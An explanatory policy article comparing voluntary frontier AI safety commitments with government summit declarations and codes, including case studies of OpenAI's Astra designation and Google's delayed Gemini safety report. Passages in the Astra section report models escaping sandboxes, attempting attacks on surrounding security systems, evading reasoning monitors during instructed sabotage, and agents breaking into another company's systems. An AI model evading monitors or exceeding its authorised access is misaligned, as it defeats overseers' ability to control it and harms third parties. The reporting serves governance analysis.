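# Voluntary frontier AI safety commitments compared with government-led summits and codes of conduct

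## Who promises what to whom

Frontier AI safety commitments are public promises about how to test, secure and, if necessary, withhold the most capable AI models. Companies have made them since 2023, usually at the urging of a government. Governments have also endorsed declarations at a series of summits, starting at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, has written a code of conduct for developers. Nearly all of this is soft law, meaning written norms that courts cannot enforce. Some places, notably the European Union, now have binding rules, but there are still few between countries.

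A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Sixteen companies used nearly the same definition in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments they made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI laws and policies. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) contains the slightly broader definition that governments had used at Bletchley, which also included narrow systems with comparable harmful capabilities.

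The earliest company promises, made in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), had a narrower scope. Where those commitments mention particular models, they cover only generative models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a new model that only matched GPT-4 was not covered. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that when eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model. All these definitions are relative, so a model leaves the frontier when better ones appear, even if its own abilities have not changed.

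A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company about its own conduct, with no legal penalty for breaking it. A summit declaration is a political text with no legal force that governments endorse at an international meeting. "Code of conduct" here means the Hiroshima Process text of October 2023, which G7 governments addressed to AI developers and which developers can choose to follow. "Code of practice" means an EU text of July 2025. Signing it is also voluntary, but developers sign to show that they meet duties under the EU AI Act, which bind them whether or not they sign.

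The concerns in these documents are fairly constant. In a statement at Seoul, published in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ministers of 27 countries and the EU described two severe risks. A model might give real help to terrorist groups or other non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons. Or it might escape human oversight by getting round its safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Cyberattacks are the other recurring concern. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help an attacker exploit them, though the White House text notes that defenders can use the same skill. Much of this was a forecast in 2023 and 2024. By September 2026, a group of national leaders was reporting, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), that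 AI systems had recently circumvented testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems.

One country cannot contain such risks by itself. A government can inspect or fine a company on its own territory, but it has much less power over a foreign developer whose model its residents reach through the internet, or whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Epidemics and computer worms also spread across borders. Governments at Bletchley accordingly called many AI risks "inherently international in nature". Very few countries host a frontier developer, so most depend on what others do. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement from a session at Bletchley, governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate frontier models developed within their own countries. They also planned to share results, where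 they safely could, with the countries where developers would deploy those models.

### Three questions in one contrast

The common contrast between companies' voluntary commitments and government-led summits and codes conflates three questions: who wrote the text, whose conduct it governs, and what happens after a breach. The answer to one is little help in answering the others.

Companies made the Seoul commitments, which concern their own conduct, but the UK and South Korean governments hosted the summit, brokered the agreement and announced the signatories. The UK government's website files the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), under "Guidance", while AGORA lists it as the proposal of a private-sector company, and each label is partly right. The White House commitments also came from both companies and government. Fortune (2023) described them as "brokered"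 by President Biden's administration, and added that they left open who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

Governments rather than developers wrote the Hiroshima code, and G7 leaders welcomed it in a joint statement (GovInfo, 2023), but it covers what developers do. In the official text, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan), the governments offer developers "voluntary guidance" to follow while they work out more lasting rules. In several places the governments wrote that "organizations commit to" do something, although no developer signed the document. Since February 2025, developers have had a standard way to describe their practices publicly, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*, which is also voluntary.

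Summit declarations mostly concern what states themselves will do. At Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU set themselves an agenda of building a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and developing policies that suit their own laws. They did no more than "encourage" companies to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, also separated the work of companies from that of countries in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a press release at the close of the Seoul summit. Companies would set risk thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would work together on where risks become severe.

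Some initiatives include both governments and companies. Ten companies joined ten countries and the EU in the Bletchley session on safety testing. Heads of government and chief executives both signed the Paris Call of November 2026, and the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) shows how the signatories divide the duties. Policy makers are to give whistleblowers secure channels, while developers are to disclose known risks and build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training.

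| Instrument | Who wrote it | Whose conduct it governs | What the text provides for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | The companies, with the US government as broker | The companies that signed | No penalty, no monitoring |
| Hiroshima code of conduct (2023) | G7 governments | Developers that choose to follow it | No penalty; voluntary public reports since 2025 |
| Declarations at Bletchley (2023), Seoul (2024) and Paris (2025) | Governments | Mostly governments | No penalty |
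| Bletchley safety-testing statement (2023) | The UK, as chair of the session | Governments and companies | No penalty |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | The companies, with the UK and South Korea as brokers | The companies that signed | No penalty; companies promise to explain changes of approach |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Experts whom the European Commission convened | Developers that sign | The AI Act's own duties still bind, with fines behind them |
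| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (2026) | National leaders and the European Commission's president | Companies and governments | No penalty |
| Paris Call (2026) | Governments and companies, with France as host | Both, with separate duties | No penalty |

The last column is nearly uniform, which is the main reason to distrust the simple contrast. A reader might expect a text by governments to have more force behind it than a text by companies. On paper it does not, except where a statute stands behind it, as in the EU. (Other laws can still attach a cost to a broken promise, even when the promise itself contains no penalty.)

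Readers also can't infer much about a commitment's content from who wrote it. In the White House commitments, companies promised to detect insider threats with protections as strong as those for their "most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". Three months later, the G7 governments put the same phrase into the Hiroshima code. In 2024, an international group of companies at Seoul repeated the heading of the White House promise, on safeguards for "proprietary and unreleased model weights", almost unchanged.

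### The instruments in order of date

- July 2023: White House commitments, from seven US companies at first and 16 by July 2024.
- October 2023: Hiroshima code of conduct, from the G7 governments to developers.
- 1–2 November 2023: Bletchley Declaration, from 28 countries and the EU.
- 2 November 2023: Bletchley safety-testing statement, from a session of governments and companies.
- 21 May 2024: Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, from 16 companies, with others joining by February 2025.
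- 21 May 2024: Seoul Declaration, from ten countries and the EU.
- 22 May 2024: Seoul Ministerial Statement, from 27 countries and the EU.
- February 2025: Paris AI Action Summit statement, from 58 countries.
- July 2025: EU code of practice, for developers with duties under the AI Act.
- September 2026: Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, from leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission.
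- 9 November 2026: Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from states and companies together.

The signatories differ from one statement to the next. The United States endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul texts, but neither it nor the UK signed the Paris statement of February 2025, according to Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025). China signed at Bletchley and Paris but did not sign the ministerial statement at Seoul, though its officials attended.

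Lists of supporters also grow after the event. The Finnish president's page listed 20 countries backing the leaders' call of September 2026, and Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reported 21 a day later. For the Paris Call, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six states and ten companies. The Dutch government's later list, published on 10 November, has nine of each, with Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK as the added states. The United States, China, Google and Meta were missing when Stanciuc covered the signing in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

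### Compliance, effectiveness and legitimacy

These promises can be judged on compliance, effectiveness and legitimacy. Compliance means doing what a promise says. Effectiveness means changing conduct and lowering risk, compared with what would have happened without the promise. Legitimacy is the right to make rules for others, and it is judged by who takes part, how they decide and what they achieve.

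A promise can score perfectly on compliance and do nothing at all. Under the third White House commitment, companies agree to treat the weights of unreleased models as core intellectual property, to limit access to staff who need it and to store the weights securely. Imagine a company that has spent a fortune training a model and already locks the weights away so that rivals cannot copy them. It signs, and carries on exactly as before. It has kept its word, and the world is no safer than it would have been. (The promise might still matter later, if it stops the company from relaxing its security when money is short. But that would be an effect on later conduct, and someone would have to show it.)

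Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create an illusion of significant action while the company changes nothing. They recommend that companies publish what they did under each commitment, partly so that outsiders can tell whether conduct changed. This would help, but it cannot establish whether the commitment caused the change, because nobody can observe the same company in the same year without it. A company might also fail to do half of what it promised and still test its models far more than it otherwise would have.

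Compliance is hard to judge unless a promise is specific enough to break. Wang and colleagues had to turn the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators before they could score anyone. Summit declarations are even harder to assess, because when ministers "recognize" a role or "note" an importance, it is not obvious what would count as a breach.

Legitimacy does not follow from either of the other two, although results count toward it. At Seoul, companies and states both made promises within two days. The law firm Freshfields, in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, observed that the companies came from around the globe, including China and the United States, whereas most of the state texts were signed mainly by Western-allied democracies. The companies therefore did better on reach, but their position on the right to decide is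 much weaker. Each company promised to set the level of risk it would treat as intolerable, with input from "trusted actors", including, "as appropriate", the government of the country where it has its headquarters. People in every other country would bear the same risk, but the companies promised those countries' governments no say in setting that level.

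## What companies promised at Seoul and after

In July 2023, AI companies made eight promises at the White House. They would attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour and have outside experts do the same, which is known as red-teaming. They would share information about risks, protect the weights of unreleased models and reward outsiders who report flaws. They would also mark AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, study harms to society such as bias, and build AI for problems such as cancer and climate change. IBM, Nvidia and Palantir were among the companies that joined in September (White House, 2023).

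The White House introduced the list by saying that companies have a duty to make products safe before release. But none of the eight promises sets a level of danger at which a company must withhold a model. A company could test a model, find that it gives competent help with a nerve agent, report the finding and release the model anyway, without clearly breaking any of the promises.

At Seoul in May 2024, companies reaffirmed all eight White House promises in a single paragraph, as "current best practices", and added a stopping rule as their main new promise. They also trimmed some of the earlier promises. The White House text lists what a public report should contain, including the safety evaluations a company ran and the results of adversarial testing, but at Seoul the companies promised only to report capabilities, limitations and suitable uses.

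### The Seoul text, clause by clause

The first 16 signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Four more had joined by 7 February 2025, according to MLex (2025): Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai. That was days before the Paris summit, which was also the deadline for the one thing every signatory had to produce. This was a safety framework, a company's published policy on how it finds, measures and limits severe risks. (Twelve of the 20 had published one by December 2025.)

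The text in AGORA has eight numbered clauses. In clause I, the companies promise to assess the risks of their frontier models "across the AI lifecycle". They must do this before deployment, but before and during training only "as appropriate". Assessments should consider what the model can do, where people will use it and how well its safeguards work, and should draw on outside evaluations "as appropriate". That phrase appears four times in the text, and three of those uses qualify the role of outsiders.

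Clause II commits each company to setting thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", and to checking whether a model has crossed one or is getting close. Each company also explains how it chose its thresholds and gives examples of intolerable situations. A closing note allows companies to define thresholds by capability, estimated risk, safeguards or context of use, provided that someone could tell whether a model had crossed them. The choice matters because a test can show that a model has a capability, but judging whether the remaining risk is too high depends on how far the company trusts its own safeguards.

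Under clause III, companies describe how they will keep risk within the thresholds, for instance by changing how a model behaves or by securing its weights. Under clause IV, when a model reaches a threshold, companies continue to develop or deploy it only if "they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". If no safeguard can achieve that, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The UK government included this promise in its announcement of the deal. It is the strongest commitment in the document, but it depends on the companies' own assessment of the risk.

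The remaining clauses are looser. In clause V, companies promise to keep investing in better risk assessment and safeguards. In clause VI, they promise to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to carry out the first five clauses, and to keep their internal governance under review. Companies are not required to include anyone independent in that governance structure.

Under clause VII, companies promise public transparency about all of this, with two exceptions. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Each company also judges for itself what is disproportionate. It should still share the withheld detail with trusted actors, such as its home government, "as appropriate". Clause VIII commits companies to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part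 in assessing their models, their frameworks and their adherence to those frameworks, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

### How a safety framework works

The idea of a safety framework is older than the Seoul summit. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced it in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by someone who worked with METR on the idea, explains the logic. If a company has declared that it is unsafe to train a model with a certain capability until certain protections are in place, it has a strong reason to build those protections early, because otherwise its own policy will delay its next product.

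Each rule therefore has the form "if a model can do this, then we must first have that". The "if" is a threshold, usually a capability such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. Tests determine whether a model has reached it. The "then" is the required safeguards, which generally include measures to stop users misusing the model and security to stop thieves copying its weights. Companies also promise to halt if the safeguards are not good enough.

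Companies' published frameworks cover the Seoul commitments unevenly. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), all twelve published frameworks contain measures for deployment, but only nine contain capability thresholds. Nine have conditions for halting deployment and eight have conditions for halting development, both of which Clause IV of the commitments covers. By METR's count, Cohere, which signed at Seoul, had neither condition in its framework.

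The thresholds also differ. For biological weapons, OpenAI's threshold is meaningful help to a novice in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's is extra expected harm "at severe scale" from people with low to medium resources. Microsoft uses a four-step scale, on which some help to an expert with a known weapon rates only as "medium". Two companies could test the same model, disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold, and both comply with clause II. An advantage of OpenAI's fixed comparison with 2021 is that the threshold does not rise each time a competitor releases a more helpful model.

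### One threshold, from test result to safeguard

OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks is the best current example, because a model crossed its upper level in 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. It covers only harms of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has two levels, and the rules for cybersecurity are as follows.

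| Level | If a model can | Then OpenAI must |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Secure the model to a "High" standard, guard against misuse before outside release, and guard against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems with no human help, or carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general goal alone | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a "Critical" standard |

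OpenAI starts with automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, so that safety training does not hide what the model can do. Staff compile the results for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold and can ask for deeper tests. If the model has crossed one, staff write a second report on the ways harm could occur, the safeguard against each and the remaining risk. The group then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision under the oversight of a board committee.

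On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, isolated its test environments, and monitored all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training.

On 1 September, OpenAI described further tests in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in the model's training data, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by a wide margin on the new version and used two previously unknown flaws.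 In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical.

OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards were sufficient. In tests with prompts designed to get round the model's training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers outside the model added further layers of defence. To see whether Astra would misbehave by itself, OpenAI gave it very hard hacking tasks and left it able to attack the surrounding security systems. Astra never tried this, while GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried it in 56% of runs. OpenAI also planned to restrict the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first.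 According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. It judged the remaining risk acceptable and released the model on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning.

The rule did have consequences. A test result led to a designation, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the protections. (It also paused some training for two weeks, but that was because its agents had broken into another company's systems.) The rule is much weaker on what safeguards are required than on what triggers them. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified what a Critical standard would be, and the critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected to that gap and to the lack of any stated level of assurance. The August and September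 announcements described many safeguards but set out no general standard against which an outsider could check them, and OpenAI itself wrote the requirement, met it and certified that it had done so within a month.

OpenAI at least disclosed a weakness in one of its main safeguards, the monitors that read the model's written reasoning. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to write down incriminating thoughts. When testers instructed Astra to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the internal monitors. The safeguard had therefore become less reliable in the model for which OpenAI needed it most.

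### A model used only inside the company

A company can use a model for its own research and coding long before it sells access to it. This internal use can also put outsiders at risk. An incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, led OpenAI to pause training. AI agents had compromised a third party's systems while taking a hacking test.

The White House commitments barely cover unreleased models. Companies agreed to red-team "major public releases" and to publish reports on public releases, so neither duty applies to a model used only internally, although they did agree to protect its weights. The Seoul commitments are broader because they cover developing models as well as deploying them, but they do not define "deploy". If the term includes use by a company's own staff, the company must assess a model before staff start using it. If it means only public release, the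 company need only carry out the assessments it finds "appropriate" before staff use the model. Under either reading, Clause IV bars a company from developing a model whose risks it cannot keep below its thresholds. Outsiders would struggle to check compliance because no clause requires a company to announce that an unreleased model exists.

OpenAI's own framework is clearer than the Seoul text here. It covers agents deployed only internally if they represent a substantial advance in capability, and the Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases. Its wording can still be disputed. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. As the table above shows, the High level requires safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. OpenAI replied,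 according to Fortune (2026), that the model had not shown "long-range autonomy", the ability to pursue a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the company was blaming ambiguous criteria instead of admitting that it had not followed its plan. The framework mentions autonomy in its description of the risk but not as a condition in the list of required safeguards, so on the wording of the list alone, the critics have the better case.

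### A model released before its safety report

In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, weeks before publishing any account of the safety tests. The order of events is fairly well documented.

- 25 March: Google releases the model, labelled "experimental", without a safety report. Within days it opens access to all users of its free service.
- 2 April: A Google DeepMind spokesperson says that the company tested the model before release and that a report is "forthcoming", as Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, record.
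- 3 April: Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, tells the news site TechCrunch that the report is missing because the release is experimental.
- 16 April: Google publishes a model card, the usual name for such a report, 22 days after release. It has a brief section on safety tests and no mention of outside testers.
- 28 April: Google adds a 17-page document with detailed results. It mentions "third-party external testers" but does not name them.
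- 29 August: The campaign group PauseAI publishes an open letter to Google from 60 UK parliamentarians of several parties.

The signatories, who included the former defence secretary Des Browne, called the delay a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments and a breach of trust with governments and the public. They also complained that the first report contained too little and that Google refused to confirm whether government bodies had tested the model. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), they demanded that Google count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name the outside testers and the dates of their tests.

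Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models underwent rigorous checks "by UK AISI and other third-party testers". UK AISI is the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body. Google told TIME that the other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that it had given the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model on 25 March. The reply was true but incomplete, and a reader could easily have taken it to mean that the British government had tested the model before its release.

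PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* argues that Google broke the spirit of clause I and explicitly violated clause VIII. "Spirit" is the right word for clause I, because the clause requires companies to assess risk before deployment, which Google said it had done. The clause calls for outside evaluations only "as appropriate" and doesn't mention publication. The promises to report publicly are in clause VII and the paragraph of best practices, and neither sets a deadline. The White House commitments call for a report on every significant public release of a model within their scope, but they don't set a deadline either.

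The charge under clause VIII is more serious. Google had promised to explain how outsiders take part in assessing its models, but when journalists asked in April whether the British or American institute had tested this model, it did not answer. The clause does not require names or a separate account of each model, so a general description of the company's process would arguably satisfy it, but that reading makes the promise nearly worthless. Google withheld for about five months a fact it could have given in a sentence, and neither exception in clause VII seems to apply.

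Google's "experimental" label is the weakest part of its defence. If a company can offer a model to hundreds of millions of people without counting it as deployed, it can postpone every duty that falls due "before deploying" for as long as it likes. The parliamentarians' first demand addressed this gap.

Other companies have also released AI systems without publishing a safety report at the same time. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later. It said it would not publish one for GPT-4.1 because the model was "not a frontier model", since other OpenAI models beat it on many tests. The Seoul definition of a frontier model partly supports that argument, and a company with several strong models can use it often.

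### A threshold that the company raises

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments may change their approach as the science develops if they publish the changes and their reasons. A company may therefore raise a threshold, even one that its newest model has just crossed, and still comply as long as it explains why. Companies should take outside input on thresholds, but they do not need outside approval.

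OpenAI's revision of its safety framework in April 2025 was an early test of the Seoul commitments. The company had previously promised not to release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. Under the new version, Fortune (2025) reported, it would consider releasing a high-risk model with appropriate safeguards, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released something similar. OpenAI described the change as a simplification to two levels, each tied to specific duties, and said in its change log that the lower levels had played no practical part in its work. The two versions are hard to compare exactly because the old limit applied to the risk a model presented, while the new levels apply to what a model can do before safeguards are considered. OpenAI published the change and gave reasons, which is all that the Seoul text requires.

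The provision about rivals concerns safeguards more than thresholds. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are substantive, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

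Companies do not always use their freedom to change their frameworks when it would be convenient. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. When Astra did, OpenAI applied the cyber threshold in almost the same words as before, although a higher threshold would have avoided that designation. Anthropic has changed its framework more often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026, including a complete rewrite in February. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI judged that admitting constraints is better than leaving promises in place that a company won't follow, but worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

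### The New Delhi commitments

At the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, companies made new promises on quite different subjects. The Indian government announced two New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which Fortune (2026) described as voluntary and endorsed by leading frontier companies. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* names Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket as Indian participants.

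Under the usage commitment, companies agreed to analyse how people use their systems and to publish the results in anonymous, aggregated form. India's technology ministry, quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, wanted evidence for policy on jobs, skills and productivity. Companies hold nearly all of this information, and a labour ministry cannot easily get it any other way.

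The other commitment is to strengthen "multilingual and contextual evaluations", which test how models perform in different languages and local settings. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcomed it as the first clear requirement of its kind, though a nonbinding one, and credited it to years of research and advocacy. A developer that tests only in English will not find out if a model that works well in English works badly in Telugu.

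A company could keep both New Delhi promises without setting any thresholds for dangerous capabilities. This change of subject matches a broader shift that the Carnegie Endowment (2026) traces through the summits, from existential risk at Bletchley to the real-world impact of AI in New Delhi. The Seoul commitments have no expiry date, so both sets still apply to companies that signed both. The two sets could overlap in multilingual evaluation, because safeguards may fail in a language that nobody has tested. A company that took this evaluation seriously would check whether its model refuses to help with a weapon as reliably in Telugu as in English.

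## What states declared about testing frontier models

Under the Seoul commitments, each company judges for itself whether its model is safe enough to release. Since 2023, governments have endorsed eight texts in which they could have taken over part of that judgement. Four questions help to compare these texts: who must test a model, when they must test it, who sees the results, and what happens after a bad result.

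A working rule about testing must specify when tests happen, who sees the results, and what follows a failure. With medicines, a drug company runs trials before the drug goes on sale, a regulator reads the data, and a drug that fails stays off the market. If the trials came after the launch, patients would already be taking the drug when problems were found. If only the company saw the data, nobody else could object, and if a failure had no consequences, the trial would only be research.

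None of the eight texts answers all the questions about testing frontier AI. Small groups of states agreed to the most demanding wording, while the largest group agreed to nothing about testing.

### Two texts at Bletchley

The Bletchley Declaration, the better known of the two texts from November 2023, has little detail on testing. In the version on the UK government's website, 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, and named safety testing as one way to meet it. They did not say when developers should test, only that developers should consider safety "across the AI lifecycle", which covers both training and use. They also encouraged developers to be open about their "plans to measure, monitor and mitigate" dangerous capabilities, so a developer could publish its plan without publishing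 the results. The declaration does not specify what should happen after a bad test result.

For themselves, the 28 countries planned national policies that would include evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing and more expertise inside government.

On 2 November a smaller group of ten countries, the EU and ten companies, which did not include China, went further. In the session's statement, which the UK government issued as chair, participants agreed that frontier models need rigorous assessment "before and after they are deployed". Developers would devise and run safety tests, and governments would see that outsiders also evaluated the models built in their own countries. These outside tests should cover threats to national security and public safety, as well as significant harms to society.

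This division gives most of the work to the US government, because eight of the ten companies were American. Everyone else depends on receiving the results. Governments therefore planned to share results with the countries where a model would be deployed, if they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately", but they made no plan to share them with the public.

The statement has no rule for a model that fails a test. Its closest provision is that governments of countries where a model is deployed remain responsible for protecting their own citizens. A government that received a worrying result from abroad could therefore act under its own law, if it had a suitable one, but nobody promised to hold the model back in the meantime.

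In a press release, the UK government presented the agreement as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for determining whether their models are safe. The agreement did give governments a role in testing, but it left release decisions to developers. If a government-backed team found before release that a model was dangerous and told the developer, the developer could still release it without contradicting the statement. The most concrete result was Britain's launch of its AI Safety Institute, whose first milestone was to have an evaluation process ready for the next generation of models, including those due out in 2024.

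### Softer wording at Seoul

Six months later, the same ten countries and the EU endorsed the Seoul Declaration. No new state had joined to weaken the text, so any difference in wording from the earlier text reflects what these governments were willing to repeat.

In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), leaders did not repeat that testing should come before deployment. They recognised the "particular responsibility" of organisations that develop and deploy frontier AI, and wrote that they "note" the promises companies had made at the same summit. Diplomats choose such verbs carefully, and "note" is weaker than "welcome", which the leaders used in the next paragraph for their own plan for scientific cooperation.

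The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) is an annex to the Seoul Declaration. In it, leaders acknowledged the Bletchley testing statement and set out their ambition for a network of government-backed institutes. They listed steps that "may include" creating evaluations together, monitoring safety incidents, and sharing information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks "as appropriate". The annex is more detailed than the Bletchley statement about what scientists might exchange, but weaker on who gets the results, because it drops the reference to the countries where a model will be deployed.

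Ministers from 27 countries and the EU met the next day. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they recognised an increasing role in "promoting credible external evaluations" of frontier models developed in their jurisdictions. The smaller group at Bletchley had recognised a role in "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken". The Seoul wording is weaker, because a government can keep its word by promoting evaluations even if none take place. The ministers also limited their role to models that "could pose severe risks" and set no deadline for evaluations.

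However, seventeen countries that had not been in the Bletchley testing session, including India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, now accepted some government role in outside evaluation.

The ministers also came closer than anyone had before to defining a bad test result. They planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations". For example, states might agree that a model crosses the threshold if, without safeguards, it gives terrorists meaningful help with a chemical weapon. Testers would then measure what the model can do with its refusals switched off. If it crosses the threshold, the remaining question is whether its safeguards are good enough. The ministers suggested criteria for assessing this, including how well the safeguards resist deliberate attack, how people might foreseeably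 misuse the model and how many people it reaches.

Under the company frameworks, two companies can test the same model and disagree about whether it is dangerous. A shared threshold would have fixed this defect, but it would only have settled what counts as a bad result. Ministers did not specify any consequence for a model that crossed the threshold.

The states' undertaking was also loosely worded. The AI Seoul Summit text contains an "ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in Paris, though the UK government announced that 27 nations had made a "new commitment" on severe risks.

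### Testing drops out in Paris and New Delhi

The Paris summit in February 2025 ended without shared thresholds. *Paris Summit* (2025), in The Brussels Times, reported that 58 countries signed the summit's statement on 11 February. The signatories called for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, wider access to the technology, and action against market concentration. They commended the two earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but did not make anyone responsible for testing models, so all four questions remain unanswered.

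The United States and the UK refused to sign the statement. It contains no duty to test models, so avoiding one cannot have been their reason.

The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 does not contain the words "risk", "safety", "frontier" or "testing", but it uses "voluntary" ten times (AI Impact Summit, 2026). In the paragraph on secure and trusted AI, countries recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policy frameworks that enable innovation. They also recognised a Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary online collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices that developers could use to test models.

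At Bletchley, governments had written of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In New Delhi they noted that it "remains important" to understand "potential security aspects".

Negotiators settled the security paragraph at least a week before anyone arrived at the summit, so leaders did not cut stronger wording at the last minute. A revised draft dated 10 February, in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), already contains the paragraph exactly as countries adopted it.

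Both texts are defensible. The hosts wanted to discuss access, jobs and development, which matter more to many countries than the behaviour of a few American and Chinese models. No country withdrew from the Bletchley or Seoul texts, so the plan to share test results still formally stands, even though the later texts do not mention it. But the Seoul ministers had set themselves a task with a deadline, and neither of the next two summit declarations mentions whether they finished it.

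The New Delhi summit did bring in far more countries. Indian officials counted 88 endorsements from countries and international organisations by 21 February, according to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). An undated list on an Indian embassy's website has 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, also undated, gives a total of 91. The embassy's list includes the United States, the UK and China, as well as Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. These countries seem unlikely to agree on who should inspect whose models.

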